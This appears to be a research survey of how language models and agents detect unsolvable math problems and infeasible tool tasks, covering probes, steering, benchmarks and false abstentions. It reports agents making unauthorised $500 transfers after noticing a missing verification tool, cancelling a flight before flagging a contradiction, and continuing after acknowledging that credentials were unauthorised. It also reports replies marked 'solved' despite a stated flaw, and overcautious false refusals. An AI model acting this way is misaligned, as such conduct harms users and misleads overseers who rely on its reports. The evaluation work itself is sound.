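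A scheduler made 193 of the 293 requests feasible. With it, the open models' failure rate was 14.8%, and stating the facts didn't reduce it. A stricter prompt, which told the models to call the right tool or say they couldn't help, reduced failures by 4.4 percentage points. But false abstentions, in which the models declined reminders they could have set, rose by 8.8 points, from about 7% of the feasible requests to about 16%.

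## Solvable and unsolvable versions of the same mathematics problem

The text of a mathematics problem determines whether it has a solution, whereas a model's ability to set a reminder depends on the product it runs in. A tester can often prove that deleting or contradicting a premise has made a problem unsolvable for everyone, while translating the problem doesn't change whether it can be solved. Pairing a solvable problem with an unsolvable version, and translating both, is therefore an unusually clear test of a model's judgements about solvability.

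*Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (2024) pairs 150 school problems with 150 flawed versions, with faults such as undefined variables and inconsistent conditions. Researchers have since extended this paired design to harder problems and other languages, and have measured what happens inside the model.

### One problem in both forms

In one competition problem, an invented town called Aimeville has 900 residents. 195 of them own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a garden spade, and all of them own a bag of candy hearts. If 437 residents own exactly two of these four things and 234 own exactly three, how many own all four?

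Since everyone owns the hearts, 437 residents own exactly one of the other three things, 234 own two of them and x own all three. Counting the rings, clubs and spades gives

437 + 2 × 234 + 3x = 195 + 367 + 562,

so x = 73.

In the unsolvable version, the town has 1,000 residents, but a later sentence still refers to "each of the 900 residents". If the other 100 people may lack candy hearts, the answer is no longer fixed. It could be 73, or 72 if three of those 100 people own one thing each.

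Someone who treats the mismatch as a typing error gets 73, whichever number they correct, because the size of the town cancels out when everyone owns the hearts. A model that answers 73 may have missed the contradiction or sensibly repaired it. Most scoring methods count either case as a failure to detect an unsolvable problem.

### Rewording and impossible premises

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Samira Golsefid turned 100 school problems into 4,473 tests and ran them on four models that have since been superseded. Six of her seven kinds of perturbation preserve the answer. The table shows the share of correct answers, weighted towards tests whose text changed more.

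| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Paraphrase | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Misspellings and other noise | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Formatting | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Longer context | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

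The two strongest models withstood every change except conflicting instructions, such as an order to ignore part of the problem. Surface changes to simple mathematics therefore have little effect on a good model's performance.

The seventh kind makes the question unanswerable. All four models recognised the problem in 92–95% of cases when essential information was missing, and in 78–90% when evidence was fabricated. But when the premise was impossible, three of the models recognised it only 7–8% of the time and usually returned a number.

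A likely reason is that a model can still do the arithmetic when a premise is impossible, but not when information is missing. If a class of 20 has 25 absent pupils (an invented example), a model can subtract and report that −5 are present. Golsefid asked for a numerical answer in a fixed format, which may have discouraged objections, but the models still objected to missing information under the same prompt.

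The weakest model, Phi-4 mini, recognised 47% of the impossible premises. Being good at arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a model will notice such premises. The exact rates are less certain than this conclusion, because each of the five types of unanswerable question had only about 80 tests and no human checked GPT-4o mini's grading of the replies.

### The same pairs in three languages

Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, used 313 solvable problems, from secondary-school to olympiad level, and 1,102 unsolvable versions with essential information removed or contradicted. Claude Sonnet 5 translated them into French and Greek. The researchers checked 100 translations in each language and found 97 of the French and 95 of the Greek accurate.

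The study covered six open models: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 30B, Llama 3.1 8B, and two Llama-based models that other developers had adapted, French-Alpaca for French and Krikri for Greek. Each adapted model received the problems only in English and the language it was adapted for.

Each model answered under two prompts. Under the standard prompt, it had to solve the problem step by step. Under the other, it had to check whether the problem could be solved with the information given, and answer "unsolvable" if it couldn't. The second prompt adds both an instruction to check and permission to decline, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Llama 3.3 70B then classified the model's final position in each response. Its classifications matched a human reader's on 93 of 100 responses.

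Under the standard prompt, the two Qwen models labelled about 25% of the unsolvable problems as unsolvable, and the other models labelled fewer. The second prompt raised the rate sharply for every model. With that prompt, Gemma and the Qwen models identified unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages.

Gemma and the Qwen models also made more false abstentions, rejecting solvable problems, in French and Greek than in English. French-Alpaca declared the most problems unsolvable in French, and Krikri did so in Greek, but each also wrongly rejected many more solvable problems in that language. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues conclude that adapting a model to a language lowers its threshold for declining in that language. With a lower threshold, a model catches more unsolvable problems but is no better at telling them from solvable ones.

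### How the probe works

The researchers also wanted to know whether a model that attempts an unsolvable problem has any internal sign that something is wrong. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Zoumpoulidi's team sampled 20 tokens from each response and recorded their activations, h, at one layer. They labelled each list according to whether the problem really was solvable. Their probe computes

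P(unsolvable) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

and training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that this number is high for unsolvable problems and low for solvable ones. A penalty keeps most of the weights at or near zero. They tried several layers and kept the one where the probe worked best.

A probe that works on new problems shows that the activations contain information about solvability. The researchers make a stronger claim by calling this information the model's "Solvability Belief". The labels come from the answer key, so the probe is trained to predict whether a problem is solvable, regardless of whether the model judges it to be. The probe may also partly be detecting text the model has already written, because the activations come from tokens in the response. For example, if the model writes that two conditions conflict, the activations after that sentence will reflect it.

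In 16 comparisons, one probe trained on all the languages together was never significantly worse than a separate probe for each language, and it was often slightly better. The information the probe uses therefore takes much the same form in English, French and Greek, even though the models' stated verdicts vary between languages. This information is somewhat clearer in English. For four of the models, the probe's AUROC was significantly higher in English than in Greek, by 2.8 to 7.9 points.

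### Agreement between the probe and the verdict

The next step was to count how often the probe's output matched the verdict in the response. These are the match rates on unsolvable problems, first under the standard prompt and then under the prompt that allows "unsolvable" as an answer.

| Model | English | French | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.27 → 0.76 | 0.25 → 0.79 | 0.29 → 0.79 |
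| Qwen3 4B | 0.48 → 0.77 | 0.53 → 0.82 | 0.54 → 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.51 → 0.80 | 0.52 → 0.82 | 0.51 → 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 → 0.51 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.31 → 0.52 |

Gemma rarely declared a problem unsolvable under the standard prompt, and the probe matched its verdict only 27% of the time. The probe must therefore have labelled roughly three quarters of these problems unsolvable. This means Gemma's activations contained much of the information needed for the right verdict while it was giving the wrong one.

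The increase in agreement to 0.76 on the unsolvable problems mostly reflects Gemma declining more often. If the probe's output stayed the same, a prompt that made Gemma call every problem unsolvable would raise agreement to about the same level. Judging whether the verdicts became more accurate also requires the results on the solvable problems, where false abstentions rose.

The paper's title refers to a further claim, that models are less faithful to their internal signal in English, the language in which they solve most problems. The evidence for this is weak. Across both prompts and all problems, agreement in English was significantly lower for only one of the six models, Qwen3 4B, and significantly higher for Llama 3.1 8B.

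### Separate directions for solvability and its expression

In an earlier paper, *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, the same team (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) examined the gap between signal and verdict more closely. They trained two probes for each of seven models on the English problems, one to predict whether the problem is solvable and the other to predict whether the model's response treats it as solvable.

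In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to count the licence plates with two different letters and two different digits, where the two letters must also be the same. It multiplied 26 × 1 × 10 × 9 to get 2,340, halved this for a spurious reason and answered 1,170. The solvability probe gave a score of +0.72, on the "unsolvable" side, and the verdict probe gave −2.59, on the "solved" side. (One could also argue that the correct answer is 0, since no plate meets both conditions.)

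A probe's weights define the direction in activation space along which its score rises fastest. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The last three columns below show how often the probes' outputs on unsolvable problems changed when the prompt allowed the answer "unsolvable".

| Model | AUROC, solvability | AUROC, verdict | Cosine | Only verdict probe changed | Only solvability probe changed | Both changed |
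|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 18.9% | 17.6% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 24.0% | 10.2% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 23.0% | 10.6% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 34.6% | 6.6% | 2.0% |

The two directions were related but distinct in every model, and in most models the new prompt mainly affected the verdict probe. Three reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before answering, gave similar results. Xiros and colleagues conclude that prompting changes a model's statements about solvability more than its internal knowledge.

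If they are right, a model's feasibility judgements could be unstable even when its representation of the task is largely stable. Small changes to the prompt could determine whether the answer reflects that representation. A developer would then need to work on how the model uses the representation when it answers, and teaching it more mathematics would help little.

The measurements support this only in part. Even if there were a single underlying direction, the cosine would be below 1 because each probe estimates its direction with some error. Llama's solvability probe is the least accurate and also has the lowest cosine, as expected if error were part of the cause. Training two solvability probes on different halves of the data would show how much error alone lowers the cosine, but the paper doesn't report this.

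The solvability probe's output also changed, on about 9% of problems for Gemma and 25% for Llama (the sum of the last two columns). These rates rose to 15% and 30% when the prompt also said that the problem was very likely unsolvable. There is no comparison with repeated runs of the standard prompt, so some of the changes in both probes may be random.

### Whether models use the signal

The main objection to all of this is that the model may not use the information that a probe finds. Belinkov (2021) raises this question in *Probing Classifiers*, pointing out that a probe is separate from the model it examines. Information can remain in the activations from earlier processing without affecting the answer.

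A probe can also succeed by detecting a feature that is only correlated with the property of interest. In one experiment in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), the activations did not contain the property, and the probe's accuracy was about 50%, as it should be. Accuracy rose when the property was correlated with another feature that the activations did contain. The unsolvable problems are edited versions of the originals, so they may differ in length or fluency, and a probe could learn those differences instead of solvability.

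Changing the activations is a better test. An experimenter steers the model by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to its activations while it is writing, and checks whether the verdict changes. When Xiros's team steered Qwen3 4B, it abstained more often, but at high strengths it wrongly abstained on 60% to 80% of solvable problems, up from 1%. They avoided most of this increase by steering only at tokens where the solvability probe already indicated "unsolvable".

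Steering Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B moved the probes' outputs as intended but had no effect on the models' answers. Neither model declined more often at any steering strength. For Gemma, the model whose agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.76, these experiments show that the activations contain information about solvability, but not that this information influences the verdict. The model may still use the information in another form or at another layer.

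Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, give better evidence that some models do use such a signal. They gave 11 open models short mathematics and programming tasks, some of them impossible, such as finding the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. They recorded activations before the model wrote anything, so the signal couldn't come from the response. After removing the main ways in which the possible tasks differ from one another, they subtracted the average activations for possible tasks from the average for impossible ones. The resulting direction separated the two groups with an average AUROC of 0.94.

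Problem length and difficulty were also checked as simpler explanations for the signal. The signal still separated answerable from unanswerable problems of matched length, with an AUROC of 0.80. It was much worse at separating hard problems from easy ones (0.61) than possible from impossible ones (0.96).

Steering then changed the behaviour of Mistral 7B. Adding the direction made the model treat possible tasks as invalid, and subtracting it made the model answer impossible tasks that it had previously recognised as impossible. In mathematics and in code, these effects were 33 to 44 percentage points larger than those of a random direction. The three other steered models responded less consistently. Qwen3 14B responded strongly to both interventions on code but to neither on mathematics.

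Du and Hu suggest that a model with such a signal might still answer because the signal doesn't seem to trigger the refusals it learned in training. Models learn to refuse harmful requests, and earlier research traced this refusal to a single direction in the activations. The direction for impossible tasks is almost at right angles to it, with an average cosine of 0.09. These tasks break simple formal rules, so the result may not extend to long problems with a hidden contradiction.

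A developer can use the signal even if the model doesn't act on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five open reasoning models on competition problems with a prompt that allowed "I don't know". The models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems. The researchers then monitored the reasoning with a probe and stepped in to encourage abstention when the probe indicated a flaw. This raised abstention to between 61% and 78% and lowered accuracy on answerable problems by at most 2.5 points.

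### Replies that state the flaw and still answer

The gap between recognising a flaw and reporting it is sometimes visible in the reply itself, without a probe. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In one pair, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push up but can't pull down. The other given values imply that the beam's left end lifts by 3.49 mm. The gauge reading matches this in the valid version, but in the flawed version it shows that the end has moved down. Two independent calculations confirmed every answer and every impossibility.

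Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems. Three other recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 between them. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but 11 then solved a corrected version and reported "solved". Software that reads only the status would record these problems as solved, although an engineer reading the full reply would learn of the flaw. Eight of the 12 failures involved the beam, where ignoring a faulty gauge is a reasonable correction, so the pattern may be less common in other problems.

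The researchers then changed the status options for four Claude models to "solved" and "flawed", and asked for the type of defect and a reason. They didn't add an instruction to check for flaws.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected | Valid problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 of 30 |
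| Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 of 16 |

A few words in the answer format therefore changed most of three models' verdicts. The words must have affected whether models checked for flaws as well as whether they reported them, because most of Opus 4.8's earlier failures hadn't mentioned the flaw at all. The change also made three of the four models solve fewer valid problems correctly.

Verdicts also varied when the prompt stayed the same. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed problems in three runs, then only 12 about a day later. The number of valid problems it solved barely changed, from 29 to 28. Yang and Wang can't tell whether the company had changed the model or whether its verdicts vary that much anyway. A single run could have given a rejection rate as low as 40% or as high as 97%.

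### Training models to detect unsolvable problems

In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on matched sets of solvable and unsolvable problems. Unlike a new prompt or answer format, training changes the model itself.

To make the mathematics pairs, the researchers had DeepSeek's reasoning model solve a competition problem, plan a contradiction with one of the conditions or solution steps, and write a new problem around it. A model then looked for the contradiction, with the plan as a hint if it failed the first time, and the researchers checked the test problems by hand. For puzzles, a program can determine whether a solution exists. To make a maze unsolvable, for example, the program blocks a junction that every route passes through, then searches the maze to confirm that no route remains.

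The training rewards a correct solution with 1 point and a correct verdict of "unsolvable" with 1 point. Calling a solvable problem unsolvable costs half a point. Suppose the model thinks a problem is unsolvable with probability p, and solves a fraction s of solvable problems. Attempting the problem earns (1 − p)s on average, and declaring it unsolvable earns p − 0.5(1 − p). Attempting is better when

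p < (s + 0.5) / (s + 1.5).

A weak model with s = 0.1 should therefore attempt any problem to which it assigns less than a 37.5% chance of being unsolvable. Without the penalty, the threshold would be about 9%, and the model could get most of its reward by rejecting nearly every problem.

The model can also reply that a problem is beyond its capabilities. The reward for this reply is positive when few of the model's attempts at the problem succeed and negative when many do. Unlike a single refusal option, this separate reply distinguishes task feasibility from model capability.

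After training, Qwen3 4B detected 87.5% of unsolvable problems, up from 38.8%, and solved 69.4% of solvable ones, up from 43.4%. Much of the gain on solvable problems came from practice at particular puzzles. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it solved 69.6%, up from 67.9%.

The penalty can do harm if the training data contain no unsolvable problems. A smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, detected 68.8% of unsolvable problems after training without the penalty and only 4.2% with it. The model was never rewarded for a correct "unsolvable" and was sometimes penalized for a wrong one, so it learned to answer nearly everything. With unsolvable problems in the data, the penalty had a milder effect on Qwen3 4B, lowering detection from 84.8% to 81.5% and raising solving from 60.6% to 62.6%.

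Detection carried over unevenly to new puzzles. It rose from 69% to 87% on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, but only from 0% to 16% on sliding-tile puzzles.

Unsolvable AIME problems remained hard for every model to detect. Gemini 3 solved 95.0% of the solvable problems but detected only 21.2% of the unsolvable ones, and the trained Qwen3 4B detected 40.4%. One unsolvable problem shows why. It describes a four-digit number N and asks for the sum of its first digit and the number formed by the other three. The description leads to N = 5694 and the answer 5 + 694 = 699. The problem also states that N and this sum leave the same remainder when divided by 7, but the remainders are 3 and 6. A model can reach 699 without using that condition, so it will notice the contradiction only if it checks the condition anyway.

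Training also did little to help the model recognize its own limits in mathematics. The trained Qwen3 4B failed about 30% of the solvable AIME problems but never replied that one was beyond its capabilities.

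## Agent tasks made impossible by a small change

The text of a mathematics problem determines whether it has a solution, but an agent may have to start a task to find out whether the task is feasible. In the household example, the payment tool might be missing from the agent's list of tools, or it might be listed but return an error every time. The agent can recognise that the tool is missing before it does anything, but it can discover the error only when it tries to pay.

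An agent also expresses its verdict by proceeding or stopping, and its actions can contradict what it says. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the user wants to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradict each other. Seven models reached the correct final verdict, but they pointed out the contradiction only after cancelling the flight, which left the user without one.

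### Removing the tools a task needs

Cheng and colleagues use an automatic procedure, FeasiGen, to find and remove the tools that a task can't do without. It requires tasks in which the agent has a fixed list of tools, and it has four steps:

1. Run GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on the original task.
2. Keep the successful runs and list the tools that each one used.
3. Find the tools that appear on every list.
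4. Remove those tools and give the task, with the same wording, to the agent under test.

Suppose three successful runs pay the household's £84 bill like this:

| Run | Bill lookup | Bank balance | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Used | Used | Used |
| Second | Used | – | Used |
| Third | – | Used | Used |

Only the payment tool appears in all three runs, so FeasiGen removes it and leaves the other two tools. If every run had also looked up the bill, FeasiGen would have removed the lookup tool as well, even though the request already gives the amount. That would do no harm, since the task is infeasible without the payment tool. It would be worse if the agent also had a standing-order tool that could pay the bill but no run had used it, because FeasiGen would leave that tool in place and the task would still be feasible.

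Two people checked 283 of the 1,036 altered tasks and confirmed that 94.7% of them were infeasible. In eight of the other 15, another tool could do the job. For example, FeasiGen had removed a dictionary but left a search engine. In two others, the request already contained the information the missing tool would have looked up.

The altered tasks come from four public benchmarks with 2,327 original tasks. Cheng and colleagues write that they kept only tasks that all three models had completed, but the success rates they report contradict this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed about 27 of the 165 τ-bench tasks (16.4%), yet 107 of the altered tasks come from τ-bench. The researchers may have collected the successful runs over several attempts or with a different prompt. The human check supports the "infeasible" labels but didn't cover whether the original tasks were feasible.

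### How often agents carry on

Under the prompt's instructions, the agent must assess whether its tools are sufficient before it starts. If they aren't, it must reply "STOP" and name what is missing, without filling the gap from its own knowledge or with unrelated tools. The false continue rate is the share of infeasible tasks on which the agent's final response contains neither "STOP" nor an equivalent statement.

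The nine models' average rates ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5 9B. On the altered τ-bench tasks, which involve long conversations and many steps, DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried on 99.1% of the time. Agents used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens when they carried on and failed as when they stopped.

Llama 3.1 405B often called no tools and instead offered partial answers or suggestions without explicitly declining the task. The scoring counts these replies as "false continues", even though the agent took no action.

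This may also explain part of a mixed result on reasoning. Letting the model reason at length lowered the rate from 75.7% to 61.1% for Qwen3.5 35B and from 72.4% to 57.8% for the 122B version, but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% for the 397B version. The paper's introduction, however, describes the improvement as consistent. Cheng and colleagues read the responses and found that reasoning led the model to suggest outside services the user could try, whereas without reasoning it simply said it lacked the tool.

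Splitting the work between two models had a much larger effect. A planner first works out which abilities the task requires, and an executor then carries out the plan.

| Planner | False continue rate alone | With a separate executor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | 57.8% | 2.6–4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8–19.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6–17.5% |

The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of executor. The paper's introduction gives the improvement as a fall from 54.6% to 17.5%, which compares DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone with DeepSeek-V4-Pro carrying out GPT-5.5's plans. The 17.5% is better compared with GPT-5.5's own 23.5%.

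### Agents that stop too often

An agent that always stops has a false continue rate of zero, so a low rate could just mean that an agent stops too often. To rule this out, we need to know how often the agents stopped on the original tasks, which Cheng and colleagues don't report. They do report success rates on those tasks, but these don't separate false abstentions from other failures.

They also publish a combined score, the share of all tasks on which the agent either correctly stops or completes a feasible task. This score can still favour an agent that always stops. On τ-bench, such an agent would get the 107 altered tasks right and the 165 originals wrong, for a score of 39.3%. All nine models scored lower when they worked alone, and the best, GPT-5.5, scored 37.1%.

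The planner results are even harder to interpret, because Cheng and colleagues ran the pairs of models only on infeasible tasks. For the combined score, they used the executor's success rate when it worked alone, which doesn't account for feasible tasks that the planner would have rejected. The 2.6% may mean that Qwen3.5 122B is good at recognising missing tools when it plans, or that it rejects too many tasks.

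### Correct answers without the tool

Cheng and colleagues report that agents correctly completed between 223 (GPT-5.5) and 678 (Qwen3.5 9B) of the infeasible tasks. They suggest that the models had memorised the answers, because the benchmarks are public.

The counts of correct completions can't be right, because for every model and benchmark they equal the total number of false continues. For example, GPT-5.5 carried on with 106 (23.8%) of the 445 altered tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of function calls, and the paper lists 106 correct completions. If the counts were right, every agent that carried on would have succeeded, but the paper also reports how many tokens agents used when they carried on and failed. The table probably lists all the false continues, in which case the number of correct completions is unknown.

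Cheng and colleagues also read 100 of these cases and found that in 91 the agent had answered directly without the required tools. Memorisation is one possible reason, but a model can also define a word without a dictionary because it knows the word. Doing so breaks the rule in the prompt, but the user still gets a correct definition. An agent cannot pay the household's bill from knowledge alone.

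### Pairs of feasible and blocked tasks

*AgentAbstain* tests agents on two versions of each task. The agent should act in one version. The other differs only in the request, the environment or the tools, and the agent should decline or ask a question. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so always acting and always stopping both score zero, and acting at random scores at most 25%. Some of the 263 pairs test whether an action is wise rather than possible, such as clearing out a folder of files marked "do not delete".

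The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs. On average, models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and abstained correctly on 59.1% of those where they should abstain.

Missing tools were the easiest of the eight kinds of blocker. The models passed an average of 67% of the missing-tool pairs, compared with 28% of pairs in which the evidence contradicted itself or the request. FeasiGen tests only missing tools, so agents would probably do worse with other blockers than they did there. The two studies roughly agree on missing tools. In *AgentAbstain*, GPT-5.5 abstained on 77.8% of the blocked versions of tasks it had handled correctly, and it stopped on 76.5% of FeasiGen's tasks.

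Liu and colleagues also ran two models three times on every task to measure how much results vary between identical runs. Their simulated tools always return the same output for the same call, so any variation comes from the agent.

| Model | Results differed between runs, should act | Results differed between runs, should abstain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.6% | 16.2% |
| Kimi K2.5, temperature 0 | 23.2% | 37.3% |

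The share of pairs passed varied by only about three percentage points between runs. A benchmark score can therefore stay stable even when many verdicts on individual tasks change.

The paired design can also show whether a more cautious agent has become a better judge. Let H be the share of blocked tasks on which the agent abstains and F the share of feasible tasks on which it abstains. Liu and colleagues calculate

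d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If an agent abstains on 84% of blocked tasks and 16% of feasible ones, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. If it then becomes more cautious and abstains on 98% and 50%, d′ is still about 2. It catches more blocked tasks, but it is no better at telling them from feasible ones.

Liu and colleagues tested a strict instruction to check each request and never guess. With it, Gemini 3 Flash passed 62.9% of pairs, up from 40.1%. Its d′ rose from 1.49 to 1.90, so the instruction improved its judgement as well as making it more cautious. False abstentions also rose, from 5.4% to 11.5%. The instruction was written with the benchmark's categories in mind, so it may help less elsewhere. It also made Claude Opus 4.7, which already abstained readily, too cautious. The same measurement on feasible tasks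 would show whether FeasiGen's planners judge feasibility better or are only stricter.

### Recognising a blocker and acting on it

An agent may carry on with an impossible task because it hasn't noticed the problem, or despite having noticed it. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) tried to separate these cases by distinguishing knowing (judging correctly whether the task is feasible), acting (doing what that judgement warrants) and holding (keeping a correct judgement and revising a wrong one when someone challenges it).

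The researchers altered tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line jobs, and from the retail part of τ²-bench, and kept the feasible originals for comparison. Some altered tasks lack something essential. In one, the agent is asked to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. Others have conflicting requirements. In a third group, which the researchers call traps, the obstacle becomes apparent only during the work. For example, the agent may discover that an order belongs to another customer only when it reads the order and the customer's profile.

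In a first test on 64 blocked Terminal-Bench tasks, GPT-5.5 identified the blocker in 54 (84.4%) but handled only 26 correctly (40.6%). Handling a task correctly meant identifying the blocker, not inventing a result, and writing a file that declared the task infeasible for the right reason.

The gap is hard to interpret because the test required agents to write a file. An agent that clearly told the user about the blocker but didn't write the file would fail, as would one that invented the missing records. Only the second would be a serious lapse, and the paper doesn't report how many of the failures in this test were of each kind.

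*AgentAbstain* gives more direct evidence that agents often proceed after the blocker has appeared. In tasks where the blocker appears midway, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the decisive information. In another 23% the agent never reached that information, and in 3% it acted too early. These figures don't prove that the agents recognised the blocker, because they may not have understood what the tool returned. In some runs, though, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 clearly did recognise it, since they acknowledged that a tool they needed for verification was missing and then made unauthorised $500 transfers.

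This has also happened outside benchmarks. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether blockers that appear late are harder to handle. Chen and colleagues found that traps were the hardest kind in both environments, and none of the three agent setups they tested handled any of 11 new retail traps. Liu and colleagues found no relation between difficulty and when the blocker appears. The type of blocker may explain the difference. In *AgentAbstain*, conflicting evidence was the hardest blocker, while a tool that fails midway was among the easier ones. The retail trap about the order's owner is a case of conflicting evidence.

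### Gains from changing the prompt and workflow

Chen and colleagues then tried to close the gap without retraining the model. An automated search repeatedly edited the agent's prompts, workflow and stopping rules, and kept the version with the highest score. One search rewarded only correct handling of blocked tasks. The other also rewarded completing feasible ones. These are the results on the tasks used for the search:

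| Environment | Search rewarded | Blocked tasks handled correctly | Feasible tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Stopping only | 45.3% → 93.8% | – |
| Terminal-Bench | Both | 53.1% → 76.6% | 55.8% → 72.1% |
| Retail | Stopping only | 42.2% → 60.9% | – |
| Retail | Both | 40.6% → 51.6% | 40.6% → 62.5% |

These gains probably overstate performance on new tasks, because the search kept whichever version scored best and ran each version only once per task. On 32 new blocked retail tasks, the version rewarded only for stopping handled eight correctly, the same as before the search. It completed only nine of 32 new feasible tasks, down from 19. It didn't decline any of them, so the search must have damaged its work in some other way. The version rewarded for both stopping and completing tasks handled ten of the new blocked tasks and completed 19 of the feasible ones. The researchers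 have no complete results for new blocked tasks in Terminal-Bench, where the gain from 45.3% to 93.8% occurred.

They also asked the agents separately for the probability that each new retail task was feasible. The AUROC of these estimates rose from 0.631 before the search to 0.858 for the version rewarded only for stopping and 0.825 for the other. The first version completed half as many feasible tasks as the second, although its estimates were about as good. Better estimates therefore didn't guarantee that an agent would complete more feasible tasks, much as a probe could detect that a mathematics problem was unsolvable while the model went on to answer it.

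### One request to reconsider

Researchers have long tested whether models abandon correct answers under pressure. In *Ask Again, Then Fail*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT "Are you sure?" after it had answered correctly. On a set of yes/no questions, its accuracy fell from 67% to 22%. Because they challenged only correct answers, they could observe only changes for the worse.

Chen and colleagues challenged wrong verdicts as well. When the agent was about to finish, they asked it once to reconsider, without hinting at which verdict was right. Their measure, challenge response asymmetry, is

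CRA = P(right after | wrong before) − P(wrong after | right before).

CRA is the share of wrong verdicts the agent corrects minus the share of right verdicts it abandons, so it ranges from −1 to 1. In the retail tasks, the agent corrected 57.9% of its wrong verdicts and abandoned 2.5% of its right ones, so CRA was 55.4 percentage points.

Suppose 60 of 100 verdicts are right at first. At these rates, the agent corrects about 23 of the 40 wrong verdicts when challenged and reverses one or two of the 60 right ones, leaving about 82 right. About 25 verdicts flip, and nearly all the flips are improvements, but the flip rate alone would make the agent look unstable. The request to reconsider doesn't change the task, so one of the two verdicts in each flip must be wrong, and here it is usually the first.

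CRA doesn't depend on how many verdicts were right to begin with, so a positive value doesn't guarantee that a challenge helps. If a share a of the verdicts is right at first, the challenge improves the total only when

0.579(1 − a) > 0.025a,

or when a is below about 96%. An agent that is already right 99% of the time would lose more verdicts than it corrected. The challenge also has a cost on feasible tasks. Of 347 feasible retail tasks that the agent had judged correctly, it wrongly abandoned 12 after the challenge.

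Running the task again might produce many of the same corrections. Suppose an agent has an independent 80% chance of being right on each run. A second run corrects 80% of its wrong verdicts and loses 20% of its right ones, giving a CRA of 60 points without any challenge. Chen and colleagues don't report a comparison with ordinary reruns. The agent could also look up new information after the challenge, so some corrections may come from further checking instead of reconsidering the same evidence. Chen and colleagues tested only one neutral request, on the tasks they had used for the search, and the agent might respond differently to repeated or hostile challenges.

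The Terminal-Bench result isn't comparable, though it looks like the opposite, with no gains, 13.1% of successes lost and a difference of −13.1 points. Before the challenge, the agent only had to abstain, but afterwards the researchers required it to meet the full standard, including giving the correct reason. An agent that abstained for the wrong reason and changed nothing would therefore count as having lost a correct verdict.

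## How confidence scores change with the wording of the question

With a cutoff of 50%, a verdict flips when the model's estimate falls from 51% to 49%, but not when it falls from 95% to 85%. The flip rate therefore depends on both how far the estimates move and how many tasks lie near the cutoff. If the estimates for 100 tasks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, lowering each by two points flips about two verdicts. If 30 of the tasks are at 51%, the same change flips at least 30.

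Asking the model for a confidence score shows how large each shift is. The experiments mostly support the view that scores are steadier than verdicts when only a few words of the instructions change, but not when the format of the reply changes. Anyone who acts on a score also needs a cutoff, and small shifts across it can still flip decisions.

### The same ranking, different decisions

In this invented example, a rewording lowers a model's confidence in every task by 20 points.

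| Task | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 75% |
| B | 85% | 65% |
| C | 75% | 55% |
| D | 65% | 45% |
| E | 55% | 35% |

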